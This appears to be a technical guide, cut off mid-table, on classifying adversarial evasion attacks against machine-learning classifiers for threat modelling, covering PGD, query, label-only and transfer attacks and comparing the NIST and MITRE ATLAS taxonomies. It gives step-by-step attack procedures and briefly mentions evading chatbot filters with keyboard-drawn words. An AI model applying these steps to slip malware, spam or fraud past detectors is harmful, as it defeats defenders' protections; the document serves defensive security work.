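# Building a matrix of adversarial attack methods and deriving evasion scenarios from it

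## Evasion attacks and threat models

In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the inputs to a machine-learning model already in use, without tampering with its training. Spammers reword a message so that a filter lets it through, malware writers pad a file so that a detector classifies it as harmless, and researchers alter a photograph slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. An attack matrix is a table that sorts published attacks by properties such as what the attacker must know and how the attacker may change the input. Security teams use it to find the attacks that apply to a particular system and write them up as evasion scenarios, which describe who attacks which part of the system, what access they have, what they change and what effect the change has.

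### Adversarial examples

The altered input is an adversarial example. Let f be a classifier, a function that takes an input x (the pixel values of an image, say, or the keyword counts of a file) and returns a label. Let y be the true label of x. The attacker adds a change d, the perturbation, and succeeds under one of two conditions:

- untargeted attack: f(x + d) ≠ y, so any wrong label will do
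- targeted attack: f(x + d) = t, where t is a wrong label that the attacker has chosen

In both cases the size of d must not exceed a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. Size can be measured in several ways, and the examples below use the largest change to any single number in the input.

The definition includes a budget because x + d counts as an evasion only if y is still its correct label. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is correct. For images, a small budget is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still see a cat. This proxy works less well for malware, where the altered file must still open and do its damage.

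Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to using that search to test security, because an attacker who can change the input by a certain amount has no reason to change it by less. They prefer to set a limit on the perturbation and look for the most confident mistake within it. The smallest perturbation is still a fair measure of a model's sensitivity, but it does not show how badly the model fails when an attacker perturbs the input up to that limit.

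### Projected gradient descent

The best-known method for the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the model's loss, a number that is close to zero when the model confidently gives the right label and large when it confidently gives a wrong one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input contains, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. If the entry for a pixel is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the input and raise the loss while holding the model's parameters fixed, whereas developers in training hold the examples fixed and adjust the parameters to lower it.

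Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method. They kept only the sign of each entry and moved every number in the input by the full budget in the harmful direction. PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, takes many smaller steps:

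xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, α is the step size and Π is the projection. In words:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number in the input by α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project: if a number now lies further than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
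5. Repeat from step 2, typically for a few dozen rounds.

In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label t and subtracts the signed step to reduce that loss.

A classifier with three inputs can illustrate this. It computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and returns label A if the score is above zero, and B otherwise. The input is (0.60, 0.30, 0.20) and its true label is A. With the usual loss for such a classifier, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient at this point is (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38), so lowering the first and third numbers and raising the second increases the loss. The budget ε is 0.10 and the step α is 0.06.

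| Stage | Input | Score | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.50 | 0.47 | A |
| After step 1 | (0.54, 0.36, 0.14) | 0.14 | 0.63 | A |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.48, 0.42, 0.08) | −0.22 | 0.81 | B |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | −0.10 | 0.74 | B |

The first step stays within the budget, so the projection changes nothing. The second step would move each number 0.12 from its starting value. The projection reduces each change to 0.10, and the label is still wrong.

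The score fell by 0.60, which is the budget (0.10) times the average size of a weight (2) times the number of inputs (3). Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this product because it grows with the number of inputs even when the change to each input stays the same. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, so with weights of the same average size, a change of less than 0.0004 per pixel would move the score by the same amount. In their test, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate after one signed step of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

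For a linear classifier the signs of the gradient never change, so one full step is the best attack and PGD gains nothing. In a deep network the gradient differs from point to point, so smaller steps help. To check how much the result depends on where PGD starts, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they concede that isolated points with higher loss may exist. The conjecture covers only attackers who keep to the stated budget.

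Anyone classifying attacks needs to be careful with the name "projected gradient descent" (PGD). In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out that it was already the name of a general optimisation method, and that the attack differs from the older Basic Iterative Method only in its random start. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

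PGD requires the model's parameters, which most attackers do not have. A query attack works without the parameters by sending inputs to the target model and adjusting those inputs based on its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the adversarial example on a surrogate model that they control, then uses it on the target. White-box means full access to the parameters, and black-box covers several quite different levels of access below that.

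### Poisoning, model theft and privacy attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes evasion from poisoning by the stage at which the attacker acts. A poisoner interferes with training by tampering with the data or the model itself. In spam filtering, Lowd and Meek demonstrated evasion by leaving the trained filter unchanged and adding words typical of legitimate mail to spam messages, which got half of the currently blocked spam past either of two kinds of filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, instead corrupted the training data, and control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

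In a privacy attack, the attacker instead wants information, such as whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues also classify model theft, or model extraction, as a privacy attack, since the attacker seeks information about the model itself. Model theft can also aid evasion, because a stolen copy makes an excellent surrogate for crafting evasive inputs.

Backdoor and energy-latency attacks are common borderline cases. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds it to an input to trigger the error. This requires access to training, so it falls outside evasion as defined here. An energy-latency attack arrives through the inputs of a deployed model, but its purpose is to make the system slow or unavailable. In 2017, Biggio and Roli published a table that classified attacks by the attacker's goal and by control of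 training or test data. Its cell for availability attacks through test data was blank, but by 2025 energy-latency attacks had filled it.

### Early history

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. In the early 2000s, spammers misspelled telltale words and added harmless ones, and in 2004 Dalvi and colleagues published the first analysis of such attacks on linear spam filters. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005. Filter makers responded by adding text recognition, and spammers then added noise to the images to defeat it.

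Attacks on malware detectors developed similarly. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), the first attempts to evade detectors of malicious PDF files used rules of thumb. In one of these attempts, by Šrndić and Laskov in 2013, only 0.025% of malicious files evaded a nonlinear classifier, and the two supposed that the nonlinearity protected it.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent to lower the classifier's score, projecting back whenever the change exceeded the budget. They lowered the score as far as the budget allowed, because a slightly stricter threshold easily stops a file that barely crosses the decision boundary. Their detectors counted keywords in PDF files. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, while adding one is easy, so they allowed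 the attacker only to add objects. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the model, who trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target, did only slightly worse.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in these experiments because their gradients were close to zero over large regions, which stalled the search. The attack worked far better when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones. Twice in this early work, a weak attack made a model look strong, so a low attack success rate in a paper deserves suspicion.

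Szegedy and colleagues set out instead to understand what image networks had learned, and found that changes too small to see could change a network's output. Some of the altered images also caused errors in networks they had not been made for, though the error rate varied. On handwritten digits, images made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in one with two layers of 100, while images made for the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors in the larger. The paper was posted online in December 2013 and formally published in 2014, and it prompted a rush of research that has since produced thousands of papers.

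### What threat modelling requires

Threat modelling means examining a description of a system, often a diagram, to find what could go wrong with its security or privacy. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises the work around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it did the job well. The third question is deliberately wider than "how do we fix it", since a team may also accept a risk or drop a feature. For the fourth, the standard in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, whose working group included Shostack, is a "good enough" job.

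In machine-learning papers, "threat model" has a narrower meaning. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, use it for a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They also warn that the attacker described is hypothetical and may bear no relation to those a given system faces, a caveat that applies to everything in a matrix.

To decide whether an attack applies to a malware detector, the team running it has to know what access the attack requires and what it changes. A list of names such as fast gradient sign method, PGD and code injection doesn't include this information. An attacker can't use PGD without either the model's parameters or a usable surrogate. Injecting code that never executes may mislead a detector that analyzes the file without running it, but, as Biggio and Roli note, it has no effect on one that runs the file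 and monitors its behavior.

A list of named attacks also leaves out any that nobody has named. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation. A team that sorts attacks by the attacker's access and the type of change can classify a blurred logo even if no paper has named the technique.

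### A two-by-two matrix

The main attacks from this section fit in a small matrix, with rows for the attacker's level of access to the model and columns for the changes the attacker may make.

| | Small changes to any pixel of an image | Additions only, to a file or message |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | Single signed step (Goodfellow and colleagues); PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | Gradient attack on PDF detectors with full knowledge (Biggio and colleagues) |
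| **Black-box** | Examples made on one network and tried on another (Szegedy and colleagues) | Legitimate-looking words added to spam (Lowd and Meek); PDF attack through a surrogate (Biggio and colleagues) |

Each combination of a row and a column is a cell, and each entry in a cell is a record of one attack under one set of assumptions. The PDF paper yields two records because it tests two levels of knowledge. A company whose mail filter has secret parameters would begin in the lower right cell, which has two entries that differ in how much access the attacker had. Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked spam through without any reply from the filter. The attacker in the PDF experiment knew which features the detector used and what type of classifier it was, and had its verdict on 100 files. Both entries are in the same cell because the axis has only two levels of access.

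## What the matrix is for and how existing ones are built

The number of access levels a matrix needs depends on its purpose. Two could be enough for an overview of research on evasion, but a company protecting its mail filter needs more, because it has to know whether an attacker who never sees the filter's verdicts can still do damage. So before choosing any axes, the builder decides whether the matrix will serve a survey, the evaluation of a defence or the threat model of one system.

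### Survey, defence evaluation or threat model

A survey has to fit a large literature into a few columns. Vassilev and colleagues put the number of papers on adversarial machine learning posted online between 2021 and July 2024 at more than 11,354. The axes therefore have to be coarse enough for a coder to fill them in from almost any paper. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, produced a table of this kind. It has 33 rows, nearly all of them for a single algorithm, and six columns:

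- scope: whether the perturbation suits one image or many
- visibility: whether people can see it
- measurement: the norm that gives its size, such as L∞ (the largest change to any pixel), L1 (the sum of the changes) or L2 (the square root of the sum of their squares)
- the attacker's knowledge: white-box, grey-box or black-box
- specificity: targeted or untargeted
- approach: what the algorithm works from, such as gradients or the model's final decisions

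They had also defined an axis for whether an algorithm takes one step or many, but left it out of the table because, by their count, all but two of the algorithms take many. An axis is of little use for sorting records when nearly all of them have the same value on it.

Someone evaluating a defence needs fewer attacks but much more detail about each. "White-box" and "small perturbation" are too vague, so the evaluator has to record the norm, the exact budget, the number of steps or queries, and whether the attacker knew about the defence and adapted the attack to it. Past experience suggests that adaptation matters a great deal. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later got past 13 published defences with attacks designed to defeat them. Without an axis for adaptation, a standard attack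 that failed and an adapted one that succeeded would share a cell and appear to contradict each other.

A threat model for a single system can leave out the axes that the system already fixes. A company that runs a face-recognition service, for example, doesn't need an axis for the type of data, but it does need detail about where inputs enter, what a user gets back, which components surround the model and what an attacker stands to gain. It also needs to include attacks that involve no algorithm, which a table with one row per algorithm would omit. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many by people seeking unemployment benefits. They wore masks, used deepfakes or submitted pictures and videos of other people. According to US prosecutors, one man later got fake driving licences past the service by wearing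 wigs.

Records made for one purpose can serve another only if they are detailed enough. A coder can reduce an exact budget to "small" in a minute, but if the record has only "small", they have to reread the paper to find the exact budget.

### The NIST hierarchy

Vassilev and colleagues had a different aim from any of these, which was to give people in machine learning and security a common vocabulary. Their taxonomy, which has the official number AI 100-2 E2025, sorts attacks by five properties:

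1. Type of system: predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates values, or generative AI, which produces text, images and the like.
2. Stage of the life cycle: training or deployment.
3. Goal: to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong outputs (an integrity violation) or to extract private information. For generative systems there is also misuse, in which the attacker gets round restrictions on what the system may do.
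4. Capabilities: for predictive systems, control of the training data, the model, the test data or the source code, and access to the model through queries. A sixth entry covers limits on the attacker's control over training labels.
5. Knowledge: white-box, black-box, or grey-box for anything in between.

NIST's diagram for predictive systems places each attacker goal at the centre of a circle, with capabilities around the rim and each class of attack connected to the capabilities it requires. The path to Evasion (NISTAML.022) runs from predictive AI to the deployment stage, then to integrity violations, then to control of the test data. Black-box Evasion, which uses query access, has its own identifier, NISTAML.025.

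The index lists evasion and black-box evasion at the same level, although black-box evasion is a kind of evasion and the chapter on evasion treats it as one. White-box evasion has no identifier, so if a coder tags an attack NISTAML.022 (evasion), readers can't tell whether the attacker had the model's parameters or the coder didn't specify the attacker's access.

The finer divisions below these identifiers appear only in prose. Black-box attacks divide into score-based ones, where the model returns its confidence in each label, and decision-based ones, where it returns only the label. Transfer attacks, which are developed on a surrogate model, have a separate heading. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's replies, while others never query the target. White-box attacks appear under headings for optimisation methods, universal perturbations (which work on most images), physically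 realisable attacks and other types of data. These headings overlap, since an attacker can use optimisation to design a physically realisable attack.

The taxonomy does not sort by data type or by norm. Leaving out data type keeps the classes general enough for one diagram to cover images, audio and network traffic. But this omission is a serious gap for a matrix of evasion attacks, because a change that is harmless in a photograph may stop a program from running.

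Even the division between predictive and generative systems has awkward cases. People use generative models for predictive tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and the chapter on evasion of predictive systems includes an attack on chatbots, in which the attacker draws a forbidden word with keyboard characters so that the chatbot fails to recognise it. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on agentic systems (those that take actions on a user's behalf) and indexes attacks on them separately. The draft by Vassilev and colleagues keeps the arrangement by life-cycle stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge.

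### ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020) arranges attack methods by stage of attack. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, also maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattack methods with the same layout. Each column is a tactic, which is a goal the attacker has at some stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. The column lists techniques for achieving that goal. The rows have no meaning, so ATLAS has only one axis, although it is called a matrix.

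The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover most of the preparation for an evasion attack. Access can mean having the whole model, using its API, using a product that contains it, or being physically present where the system collects its data.

During staging the attacker prepares the input, a technique that MITRE calls Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043). It has five sub-techniques:

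- White-Box Optimization: the attacker optimises the input directly against the target. MITRE considers this the most effective approach.
- Black-Box Optimization: a query attack. It generally works less well than white-box optimisation, and the owner may be monitoring the queries.
- Black-Box Transfer: a transfer attack with one or more surrogates, which MITRE calls proxy models.
- Manual Modification: the attacker changes parts of the input that seem likely to matter, often by trial and error.
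- Insert Backdoor Trigger: the final step of a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds the planted pattern to an input.

The general description of Craft Adversarial Data mentions only the first four, so a reader who stops there will miss the backdoor trigger. This omission doesn't matter for an evasion matrix, because backdoor attacks are not evasion attacks. Copying the whole technique into an evasion matrix would also bring in energy-latency attacks.

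Using the prepared input is a separate technique, Evade AI Model (AML.T0015). It covers data that a model fails to identify correctly, such as malware that a detector passes as harmless, and deepfakes that a model misclassifies as a genuine face or voice. A deepfake can be made without an original input, and then there is no perturbation to measure. An attacker may use evasion to get into a system, to stay hidden, or to cause damage directly, so the technique can serve more than one tactic.

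Each technique in ATLAS has tags for the type of system and a label for how well established it is, but no field for the size or kind of perturbation or for whether the attack is targeted.

### One attack in both designs

Eykholt and colleagues devised an attack on a road-sign classifier that uses black and white stickers. A camera sees a sign from many distances and angles, so they designed the pattern to keep working as conditions change. The survey table by Machado and colleagues also includes a row for this attack, which makes a useful third comparison.

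| | NIST hierarchy | ATLAS | Survey table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's knowledge** | White-box, by chapter heading only | Full AI Model Access | White-box |
| **Goal** | Integrity violation | Evade AI Model | No column |
| **Error wanted** | No class | No field | Targeted |
| **Method** | Evasion | White-Box Optimization | Gradient |
| **Kind of change** | Physically realisable, by heading only | Physical Environment Access | Physical; one image; L1 and L2 norms |
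| **Course of the attack** | Deployment stage | Five techniques in sequence | No column |

In ATLAS, an attacker who used this method on a real system might go through these techniques:

1. Obtain the classifier (Full AI Model Access).
2. Compute the sticker pattern (White-Box Optimization).
3. Try it on a copy of the model (Verify Attack).
4. Go to the sign and attach the stickers (Physical Environment Access).
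5. Cause the classifier to misread the sign (Evade AI Model).

A defender can use this list to look for places to intervene. Guarding the model's parameters would interfere with the first step, while the third is hard to detect because the attacker does it offline. The NIST identifier and the survey row don't contain a comparable sequence of steps.

The ATLAS sequence, however, doesn't distinguish a few large stickers from a faint pattern across the whole sign, so a team that wants to know whether smoothing out faint noise would protect its classifier can't use it to pick out the relevant attacks. The NIST identifier, NISTAML.022, doesn't help either, because it covers both the stickers and an invisible change to a digital image. The survey row includes the norms and the targeted error, but its visibility column has the entry "physical" where a reader would expect to learn whether a driver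 would notice the stickers.

If the attacker prepared the stickers on a surrogate model instead, the first two steps in ATLAS become Create Proxy AI Model and Black-Box Transfer. In the NIST hierarchy, the attack now counts as black-box. But Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box evasion in terms of queries to the target, and this attacker may have made none.

### Rules for axes and values

A matrix should record assumptions about the attacker in separate fields from the algorithm. Machado and colleagues define a gradient-based attack as one that uses the target model's own gradient, which normally requires its parameters. Yet they mark six of their 16 black-box rows as gradient-based. The table doesn't show whether those attackers took the gradient from a surrogate or needed more access than "black-box" suggests.

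The same table classifies Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation as a black-box attack based on approximation. The technique defeats defences that hide the gradient. The attacker approximates the gradient only where a defence blocks it and computes the rest from the network, which requires the network's parameters. "Approximation" fairly describes the algorithm, but it does not determine what the attacker must have.

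Mixing access with method also separates attacks that a defender would want to see together. Zeroth-order optimisation and natural evolution strategies both estimate a gradient from confidence scores. Vassilev and colleagues list both as score-based, whereas Machado and colleagues put them in different categories. A company considering withholding its model's scores needs to find both. ATLAS has a milder form of the problem. Its "White-Box Optimization" entry combines access with method, while "Manual Modification" gives only the method, so the same entry covers an insider with the model's parameters and a spammer guessing from outside.

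Values on an axis should also be mutually exclusive. An axis fails this test if two of its values apply to a single attack under a single set of assumptions. The survey's visibility axis fails because the stickers are physical and people can also see them. "Physical" belongs on an axis for where the attacker makes the change. Ten of the 33 rows have both "targeted" and "untargeted" in one cell because the algorithm can do either. In these cases the axis is sound but the row is too broad, so the coder should split it into two records if the paper tested both versions.

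Exclusive values still need written definitions. Machado and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who knows the classifier but not the defence. Vassilev and colleagues also apply the term to an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Two coders following different definitions would disagree about many papers, even if neither made a mistake.

Every axis should allow "not stated". If a paper on transfer attacks doesn't mention whether the surrogate's training data overlapped with the target's, the coder should not have to choose between "yes" and "no". "Not applicable" is a different answer, suited to cases such as the query count of an attack that makes no queries. Recording where in the paper each value came from also helps. Machado and colleagues give the norm in Szegedy and colleagues' original attack as L∞, while Vassilev and colleagues give it as L2,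 and a page reference would let a reader quickly check which is right.

Finally, the matrix should have few axes, because the number of cells is the product of the number of values on each axis. Five levels of knowledge, six kinds of change and five kinds of target give 5 × 6 × 5 = 150 cells. With 33 records, at least 117 cells would be empty. Even 150 records placed at random would leave about 55 cells empty on average, because each cell has a (149/150)¹⁵⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting none.

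Real attacks also cluster, leaving many cells empty. Sorting the survey table by knowledge (three values), specificity (two) and approach (four) gives only 24 cells. The 33 rows occupy 11 of them, even when a row with several values is counted in every cell it fits. Fourteen rows fall in one cell, for white-box, targeted, gradient-based attacks.

Adding an axis for specificity (targeted or untargeted) would double the grid from 150 cells to 300. Adding "not stated" as a value on each of the three original axes would instead give 6 × 7 × 6 = 252 cells. It is better to list incomplete records below the grid and to keep properties such as specificity as fields that a reader can filter by.

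### Table, tree or tagged database

A flat table like the survey's is the easiest form to read and check. It suits a few dozen records that share a handful of properties. A larger table becomes unwieldy, and splitting rows that have several values for one property makes it even longer.

A tree such as the NIST hierarchy gives each class a definition and a place, and different branches can have different subdivisions. But the builder must choose which property comes first, and finding attacks by any other property means searching several branches. A defender who wants every attack that requires only query access has to look under availability, integrity and privacy. Some classes also need more than one place. Model poisoning has three identifiers in the NIST index, one each under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks.

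In a tagged database, each record has a field for every property, and a table is one way to display the records. MITRE publishes ATLAS as a structured file that works partly this way. A technique that applies to predictive, generative and agentic systems has three tags, so it needs only one entry. The drawbacks are that nobody can take in the whole database at a glance and that inconsistent tags make searches miss records.

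For the threat model of one system, the database is usually worth the extra work, because the team will ask questions that it did not foresee when it chose the axes. A spreadsheet is enough to begin with. The NIST and ATLAS identifiers can go in as tags, so that other teams can match the records to their own. The sticker attack might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| **Attacker's knowledge** | Model's architecture and parameters |
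| **Kind of change** | Stickers on the physical object |
| **Norm** | L1, L2 |
| **Target** | Road-sign classifier |
| **Error wanted** | Targeted |
| **Queries to the target** | Not applicable |
| **Algorithm** | Gradient-based optimisation |
| **NIST identifier** | NISTAML.022 |
| **ATLAS identifiers** | AML.T0044, AML.T0043.000, AML.T0042, AML.T0041, AML.T0015 |

The first, second and fourth fields can serve as the axes of the 150-cell grid. A team with only one classifier to protect can drop the target axis and use a 30-cell table that crosses knowledge with kind of change.

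## Recording what the attacker knows

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box are too coarse for the knowledge axis because each covers attackers who have to use different methods. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data. Under this definition, an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data is grey-box, although PGD works just as well for them. An attacker who knows only the architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers) is also grey-box, but can't run PGD on the target.

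"Black-box" is just as broad. It covers attackers who see scores and attackers who see only labels, and Serban and colleagues point out that these attackers may be able to send any number of queries or only a few. Some researchers also disagree on whether the term includes transfer attacks. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 attacks, includes them but mentions a recent survey that treats them as a separate category.

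The attacker's choice of method depends mainly on whether they get the target's parameters, its scores, its labels or nothing.

### Parameters: exact gradients

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the exact gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network, whatever the size of the input. PGD repeats this a few dozen times. The attacker runs everything on their own computer, so they can make as many attempts as they like without the model's owner noticing. Biggio and Roli recommend assuming the attacker has the parameters when testing the worst case.

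### Scores: estimated gradients and random search

An attacker who receives scores can estimate the gradient by trial. They raise one number in the input slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two losses, which they can calculate from the model's confidence in the correct label. For input number i and a small change h, the estimate is

gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. In the three-input classifier from the PGD example, changing the first input from 0.60 to 0.61 gives a loss of 0.4666, and changing it to 0.59 gives 0.4817. The difference divided by 0.02 is −0.76, the same as the exact gradient. The whole gradient takes six queries.

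This requires many queries for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries at two per value. Ten steps of PGD would take more than three million queries.

Attackers can save queries by estimating the gradient roughly. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which *Back in Black* (2021) lists among the first score-based attacks, updates a few values at a time. Natural evolution strategies add a faint random pattern to the whole image, subtract the same pattern from the original image, and compare the two losses to see whether the pattern raises the loss. Fifty patterns require 100 queries, and their average, weighted by the differences in loss, gives a usable direction.

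Random search doesn't estimate a gradient. The Square attack, for example, works roughly like this:

1. Start with an image within the perturbation budget.
2. Change the colour of a randomly chosen square, staying within the budget.
3. Query the target and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.
4. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
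5. Repeat until another label overtakes the correct one or the queries run out.

Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, need more.

### Labels: following the decision boundary

Neither method works directly if the target returns only a label. A slight change to one pixel almost never changes the label, so both queries in a pair get the same answer and the estimated gradient is zero. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, so a label-only attack begins with an input that the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original:

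1. Start with random noise or, in a targeted attack, a real image with the target label.
2. Move in a straight line towards the original image, using repeated halving to find where the label changes. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.
3. From a point just on the wrong side, take a small random step along the boundary and a small step towards the original.
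4. Keep the new point if the label is still wrong, and otherwise try another step.
5. Repeat until the perturbation is small enough.

The Boundary Attack, the first prominent attack of this type according to *Back in Black*, takes random steps and keeps or rejects each one. HopSkipJump needs fewer queries because it first sends a cluster of slightly different inputs around a boundary point. The answers show which side of the boundary each input falls on, and the attacker uses them to estimate the direction that leads most directly away from the correct label.

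Score-based attacks usually stay within the perturbation budget and search for an error, whereas these attacks keep the error and reduce the perturbation. An attacker who runs out of queries still has an input that the model misclassifies, but the change may be easy to see. Some papers therefore report the average perturbation size after a given number of queries, which a coder can't convert into a success rate for a fixed perturbation budget.

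### No replies: transfer from a surrogate

An attacker who gets no replies from the target can still run a gradient attack on a surrogate. The result transfers to the target if the two models make similar mistakes, as models trained for the same task often do. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Demontis and colleagues that identifies the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main factors in transfer.

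Simple gradient attacks transfer poorly between models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 1,000 images, using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and letting each pixel value change by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The Basic Iterative Method, which is PGD without the random start, fooled the surrogate 99.6% of the time. It fooled VGG-16, another image network, only 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, only 7.5%. The perturbations exploited peculiarities of the surrogate that the other models did not share.

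Newer transfer attacks are designed to avoid those peculiarities. Some average the gradient over successive steps, some compute it on resized, shifted or rotated copies of the image, and others attack several surrogates at once. The best method in the benchmark, OPS, combines many transformations with random perturbations. Using the same surrogate, it reached 98.8% on VGG-16 and 90.6% on the transformer. It reached 60.9% on a model with adversarial training, a defence in which developers train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

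Researchers often give transfer attackers more help than "black-box" suggests. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar et al., 2025) reviewed 18 methods and found that nearly all the tests used surrogates and targets with overlapping training data, and all used overlapping labels. To measure the effect, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million images from services such as Flickr and trained their own surrogates on some of them. Attacks prepared on four such surrogates reduced the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 58% to 61%. When the same four architectures were trained on ImageNet itself, the drop was 71.93%. The ImageNet surrogates also had all 1,000 of the target's labels, while the others had at most 25, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the labels.

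A matrix should split "no replies" into two levels, according to whether the attacker has the target's training data. This makes five levels in total: parameters, scores, labels, no replies with training data, and no replies without it.

Some attacks combine a surrogate with queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an "adversarial transfer" attack with a budget of 150,000 queries to the target. The attack cannot be carried out as described without those queries, so it would be wrong to enter "no replies" on the basis of its name. In BASES, one of the attacks tested in *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), the attacker combines ten surrogates and uses the target's scores to adjust the weight of each, and so searches for ten weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. The coder should enter the most informative reply that the attacker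 uses at any stage, including while building the surrogate, and record the surrogate in a separate field.

### Biggio and Roli's four parts

These levels describe access to the target but leave out much of what an attacker may know in advance. Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts, θ = (D, X, f, w):

- D: the training data
- X: the features, meaning the properties of an input that the model uses
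- f: the learning algorithm, together with the objective that it minimises in training
- w: the trained parameters and, in some cases, settings chosen before training

A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only partial knowledge of that part or a substitute for it. Four combinations have names:

| Setting | Data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect knowledge** | D | X | f | w |
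| **Limited knowledge, surrogate data** | D̂ | X | f | ŵ |
| **Limited knowledge, surrogate learner** | D̂ | X | f̂ | ŵ |
| **Zero knowledge** | D̂ | X̂ | f̂ | ŵ |

The attacker in the PDF experiment belongs in the second row, because they lacked only the training data and the parameters. The attacker in *FRAUDability* (2023), who looks for bank customers whom a fraud detector protects poorly, belongs there too. The features need a separate entry in cases like these, because an outsider may not know which properties of a payment a bank's detector examines, whereas an image classifier's inputs are known to be pixels.

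Even the "zero knowledge" row has hats instead of blanks because, as Biggio and Roli argue, an attacker always knows what the classifier is for and so has some idea of its data and features. For instance, someone attacking an animal classifier can safely assume that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

The main weakness of the four parts for an evasion matrix is that they don't distinguish an attacker who sees the classifier's scores from one who sees only its labels. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) uses a version with a fifth part for the feedback the attacker gets from the classifier. The four parts also have no entry for defences. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) treats knowledge of defences as implied by the other parts, which makes it hard to record an attacker who knows the model well but doesn't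 know about its defence.

### Fenaux and Kerschbaum's oracles

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, give both replies and defences a place. They sort what an attacker of an image classifier may know into four categories:

| Category | Possible information |
|---|---|
| **Model** | Parameters; scores; labels; exact architecture; a list of possible architectures that includes the right one |
| **Data** | The training data; other samples from the same distribution; data from elsewhere |
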